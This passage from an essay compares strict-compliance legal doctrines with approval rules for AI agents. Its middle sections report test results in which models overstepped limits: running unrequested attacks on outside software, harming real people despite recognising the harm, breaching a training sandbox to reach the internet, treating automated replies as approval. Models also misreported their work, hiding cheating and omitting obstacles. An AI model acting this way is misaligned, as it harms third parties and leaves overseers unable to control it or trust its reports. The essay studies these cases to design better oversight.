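Surgery, nuclear plants and letters of credit fit well with the expectation that strict tests apply where deviations cannot be settled afterwards. Perfect tender does not fit well, because a green chair has a market price, the seller can pay for it, and furniture dealers know how much one odd chair matters. An agent's duty to stay within its authority also fits poorly, since a human agent who overspends by $50 can repay the money.

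Conversely, courts don't always apply a strict test to harm that money can't undo. A driver can kill somebody, but courts usually judge his driving by whether he took reasonable care. They judge how well a surgeon operates by a similar standard. Mohr's surgeon faced a strict test only because he chose which ear to operate on. A bad cut can be as permanent as an unwanted one, so permanence can't fully explain why courts apply a strict test.

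The perfect tender rule makes more sense as the result of weighing uncompensated loss against the burden of stopping to ask. Strictness is justified when the assumptions behind materiality fail, because that loss is then larger. It is also justified when stopping is easy, as it is for a seller who can put the rejected chairs on a truck and sell them elsewhere. A separate reason for strictness is that the decision belongs to someone else, which explains the rules on consent to surgery and an agent's authority. Mohr, for example, could refuse even an operation that every doctor in Minnesota would have recommended.

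Perfect tender also shows how a party can misuse a strict test. If a buyer agrees to pay $10,000 for chairs and the market price then falls to $7,000, one green chair in an order for another color gives the buyer an excuse to reject them all and save $3,000 by buying elsewhere. A company needs no excuse to stop its own AI agent, but a customer who has agreed to a fixed price with a vendor might use a trivial deviation to get out of the deal.

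Each of the three reasons for strictness applies to some of an AI agent's deviations. Some of the harm is permanent, the agent loses nothing when someone stops it, and many of the decisions belong to the principal. But no reason applies to every deviation, which is a reason to choose the trigger carefully.

### What developers tell their agents

Developers have already chosen some triggers. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, says a model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask for clarification as appropriate. The model should also control side effects and stay within bounds to limit mistakes in carrying out a task. The Model Spec also calls for an agreed scope of autonomy, covering the smaller goals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must pause for approval.

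The trigger there is mainly authority, followed by expected harm, and the wording of a plan matters less. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in details itself while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is close to implied authority in agency law. It also depends on shared norms, because an agent can only fill in details reasonably if it knows what people in the principal's position consider reasonable. A test of authority avoids measuring the harm, but deciding how far the authority extends still relies on the fourth assumption.

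Anthropic's constitution, its published account of how its Claude models should behave, gives more weight to irreversibility. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care over potentially destructive actions, since a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Because waiting can hold up a long task, Anthropic also encourages Claude to keep working in the meantime where it can, for example by making reversible choices.

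Approval steps in agent products use a cruder trigger. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can typically read a project's files freely but, depending on the user's settings, ask before they run certain commands, use the network or change anything outside the project folder. The trigger is authority in a narrow technical sense, based on the kind of action and where it takes effect. Software can enforce this easily, but the trigger misses anything that depends on meaning. An agent with permission to edit the project can replace the named library without leaving the folder, and an agent with permission to delete old files may be unable to tell that one of them is the company's only tested backup.

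None of these rules makes departure from the text of an approved plan a sufficient reason to stop. Developers have good reason to avoid that trigger, because plans contain many details that nobody cares about. But without it, a principal like Kent, who cares about one particular detail, has little help in enforcing the wording.

### How well agents keep to a limit

A written limit is useful only if agents respect it. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out serious, unrequested attacks on software outside the scope of its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that this happened in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for OpenAI's earlier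 GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI normally uses to block such activity, and no live systems were involved. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings weren't real and behaved differently as a result.

The figures are useful mainly for showing how a strict rule fails. They come from demanding security tasks, and AISI ran GPT-5.5 on a smaller set of them, so they don't predict how often an agent will misbehave while moving a customer database.

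AISI found that Astra sometimes identified an act as outside the permitted scope in its written reasoning, then justified going ahead. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that its justifications included that the act was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. An agent that reasons this way applies a materiality test where its instructions set a limit on its authority. Mohr's surgeon could have given the same two justifications more truthfully, and the court would still have rejected both.

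Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A strict rule therefore has to define what counts as approval as well as when the agent must ask. A sensible definition would require a named person to approve a specific act and treat silence or a general remark as a refusal.

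Clear wording helps a great deal. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes an earlier AISI test in which Astra acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions did not address internet access, but in only 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they expressly prohibited it. In the later simulations, Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI had rewritten the instructions to put everything unlisted out of scope. Every plan should contain an express prohibition, since adding one takes little effort, but it can't be the only protection against a disaster.

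OpenAI's own testing ranked the models in the opposite order. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its assigned scope. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.2 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in 0.0 per cent. In remarks quoted by Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, took the fall from a high rate to almost zero as a sign that OpenAI had suppressed particular misbehaviour without solving its cause.

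AISI's result gives his suspicion some support, though differences between the two tests could also explain the reversal. In a 9 September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, which is a practical difficulty for a principal because every new plan is a new setting.

Also, not every agent would respect a limit based on harm. In July, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet (AISI attributed 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5). The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI later found the model would agree that proceeding was harmful and then proceed. Evidence that the target was a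 real person with no connection to the test did not make it proceed less often. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. The choice of model evidently matters a lot, but an instruction to stop before doing harm gives little protection if a model can correctly answer that an act would do harm and carry it out anyway.

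A principal may not be able to rely on an agent to report its own violations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) quotes the definition of cheating that AISI used in its July tests, which covers any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to reach a task's goal. The definition does not depend on whether the action causes harm. Every model tested attempted to cheat, and AISI found that models did not reliably report it when asked.

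### The price of strictness

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because the model didn't keep to its limits well enough. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on 28 September. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation or on reporting its work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in testing the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had and hadn't done.

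The model had also become less prone to stopping before it had fully completed a task, which OpenAI calls model laziness, and customers would have liked this improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is still hard to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles. A refused login may be a fault the principal wants the agent to work around, or a limit the principal wants it to respect. An agent that treats every obstacle as a limit will abandon a ten-hour migration because a folder name is misspelt.

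OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to a system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Such an omission could hide the event that led an agent to depart from its plan.

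Strict approval also takes up principals' time. If a migration departs from the plan's text 30 times and each question costs $20, the questions alone cost $600. Waiting for 30 answers could also stretch a one-day job to a week.

Principals may also stop reading the requests. A rough comparison is hospital prescribing software, which interrupts doctors with drug safety warnings. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these warnings. Many of those overrides were probably right, but someone who rightly dismisses most warnings will find it hard to stay alert for the ones that matter.

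A strict rule can be less safe than a lenient one if it sends a reviewer more requests than she has time to read. Suppose she has 100 minutes a day for an agent's requests and needs ten minutes to understand each one. The agent proposes 100 departures from its plans that day, two of them dangerous. Under the strict rule, she receives all 100 requests, reads ten chosen more or less at random, and approves the rest unread. On average, she catches 0.2 of the two dangerous departures. If a more lenient rule sends her only ten requests but misses a tenth of the dangerous departures, she can read all ten and catches 1.8 on average. The strict rule would do better if she rejected whatever she had no time to read, but that would hold up 90 pieces of mostly harmless work each day.

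Banks and traders have faced a similar problem with letters of credit. In a 2000 article, the law professor Ronald Mann examined about 500 letter-of-credit transactions and found discrepancies in nearly three quarters of the sellers' presentations. The buyers almost always waived them. In practice the strict test rarely prevented payment, but it gave the buyer a chance to refuse. That chance is useful when the buyer reads the documents and waives the discrepancies because it wants the goods, but much less useful if the buyer waives them out of habit.

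An agent needs to ask fewer questions if it can work freely inside a boundary that it can't cross. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that confining Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its internal use. The American nuclear regulator relaxed its approval rule in 1999 for a related reason. Under the old rule, even a very small increase in the probability of an accident could require prior approval. The revised rule lets operators make changes without approval if they increase that probability only minimally, which leaves the regulator more time for the changes that matter.

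A boundary also needs monitoring. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train without internet access found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

### The migration under two rules

The three deviations in the database migration show what a principal gains and loses by being strict. Under a strict rule, the agent must get approval before any departure from the text of the plan. Under a mixed rule, it needs approval only in these cases:

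- the act is outside the authority that the plan gives it, such as access to particular accounts or dealings with particular firms;
- nobody could undo the act in time;
- the act departs from a term that the principal has marked as fixed.

The agent may make any other departure from the plan if it records the departure. The principal later reviews the record and applies the usual materiality test, so the doctrines of substantial performance and cure still govern most of the work.

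| Deviation | Strict rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent library | Ask first | Go ahead and record the change, unless the principal has marked the library as fixed |
| Backup deleted before the check | Ask first | Ask first, because the company has no other tested copy |
| Records sent to the cleaning service | Ask first | Ask first, because the plan gives no outside firm access |

The mixed rule removes one question out of three here and would remove a larger share in most real jobs. If only three of the 30 departures needed approval, and each of the other 27 left an expected uncovered loss of $2, the mixed rule would cost $60 in questions and $54 in losses, a total of $114, compared with $600 for the strict rule. If the average uncovered loss rose to $20, the two rules would cost the same, assuming somebody reads all 30 requests under the strict rule.

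The library is the weak point because the agent will replace it without asking if nobody marked it as fixed, even if the security staff had a reason for choosing it. The company can usually reverse the change once somebody reads the record of it, but a library runs with the agent's own access, and a bad one could copy the records before anyone looks. A company that worries about this should make the choice a question of authority by giving the agent a list of approved libraries and blocking everything else. The company then has to think of the whole category only once, which is easier than remembering every detail that might matter.

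For the backup, the mixed rule depends on somebody knowing that no other tested copy exists. The agent may not know, or may be wrong, like the agent that deleted the PocketOS database after making wrong assumptions about what its command would affect. The safer default is to treat an act as irreversible until somebody has shown that it can be undone. The agent will then ask some unnecessary questions about deletions, but very few about code edits, where the earlier version is plainly still available.

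The transfer to the cleaning service is the easiest of the three to classify. The agent only has to recognise that the service is an outside firm and that the plan gives outside firms no access, without estimating the harm to customers or predicting how a judge would value their privacy. Even if the agent misclassifies the transfer, a technical block on sending files outside the company would stop it.

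The principal won't always be available to answer. *Mohr* allowed for emergencies, and a mixed rule needs a similar, narrow exception. If the old server begins to fail overnight, the agent could copy the records to another of the company's machines, because somebody can delete the extra copy later, but it should not send them to an outside firm for safekeeping. There is no emergency if the agent can safely wait, as it nearly always can before deleting a backup.

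A principal could also begin with the strict rule and relax it as the agent builds up a good record. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what its principal authorises it to do, and analyses arrangements in which the results of monitoring affect later permissions. The prospect of wider permissions may not motivate an agent, but its record is still evidence of how it behaves, though much weaker evidence of how the next version will behave. In AISI's simulations, the rate of serious out-of-scope attacks rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. A company that had relaxed its rules because of GPT-5.5's record should have tightened them again before installing GPT-6 Astra.
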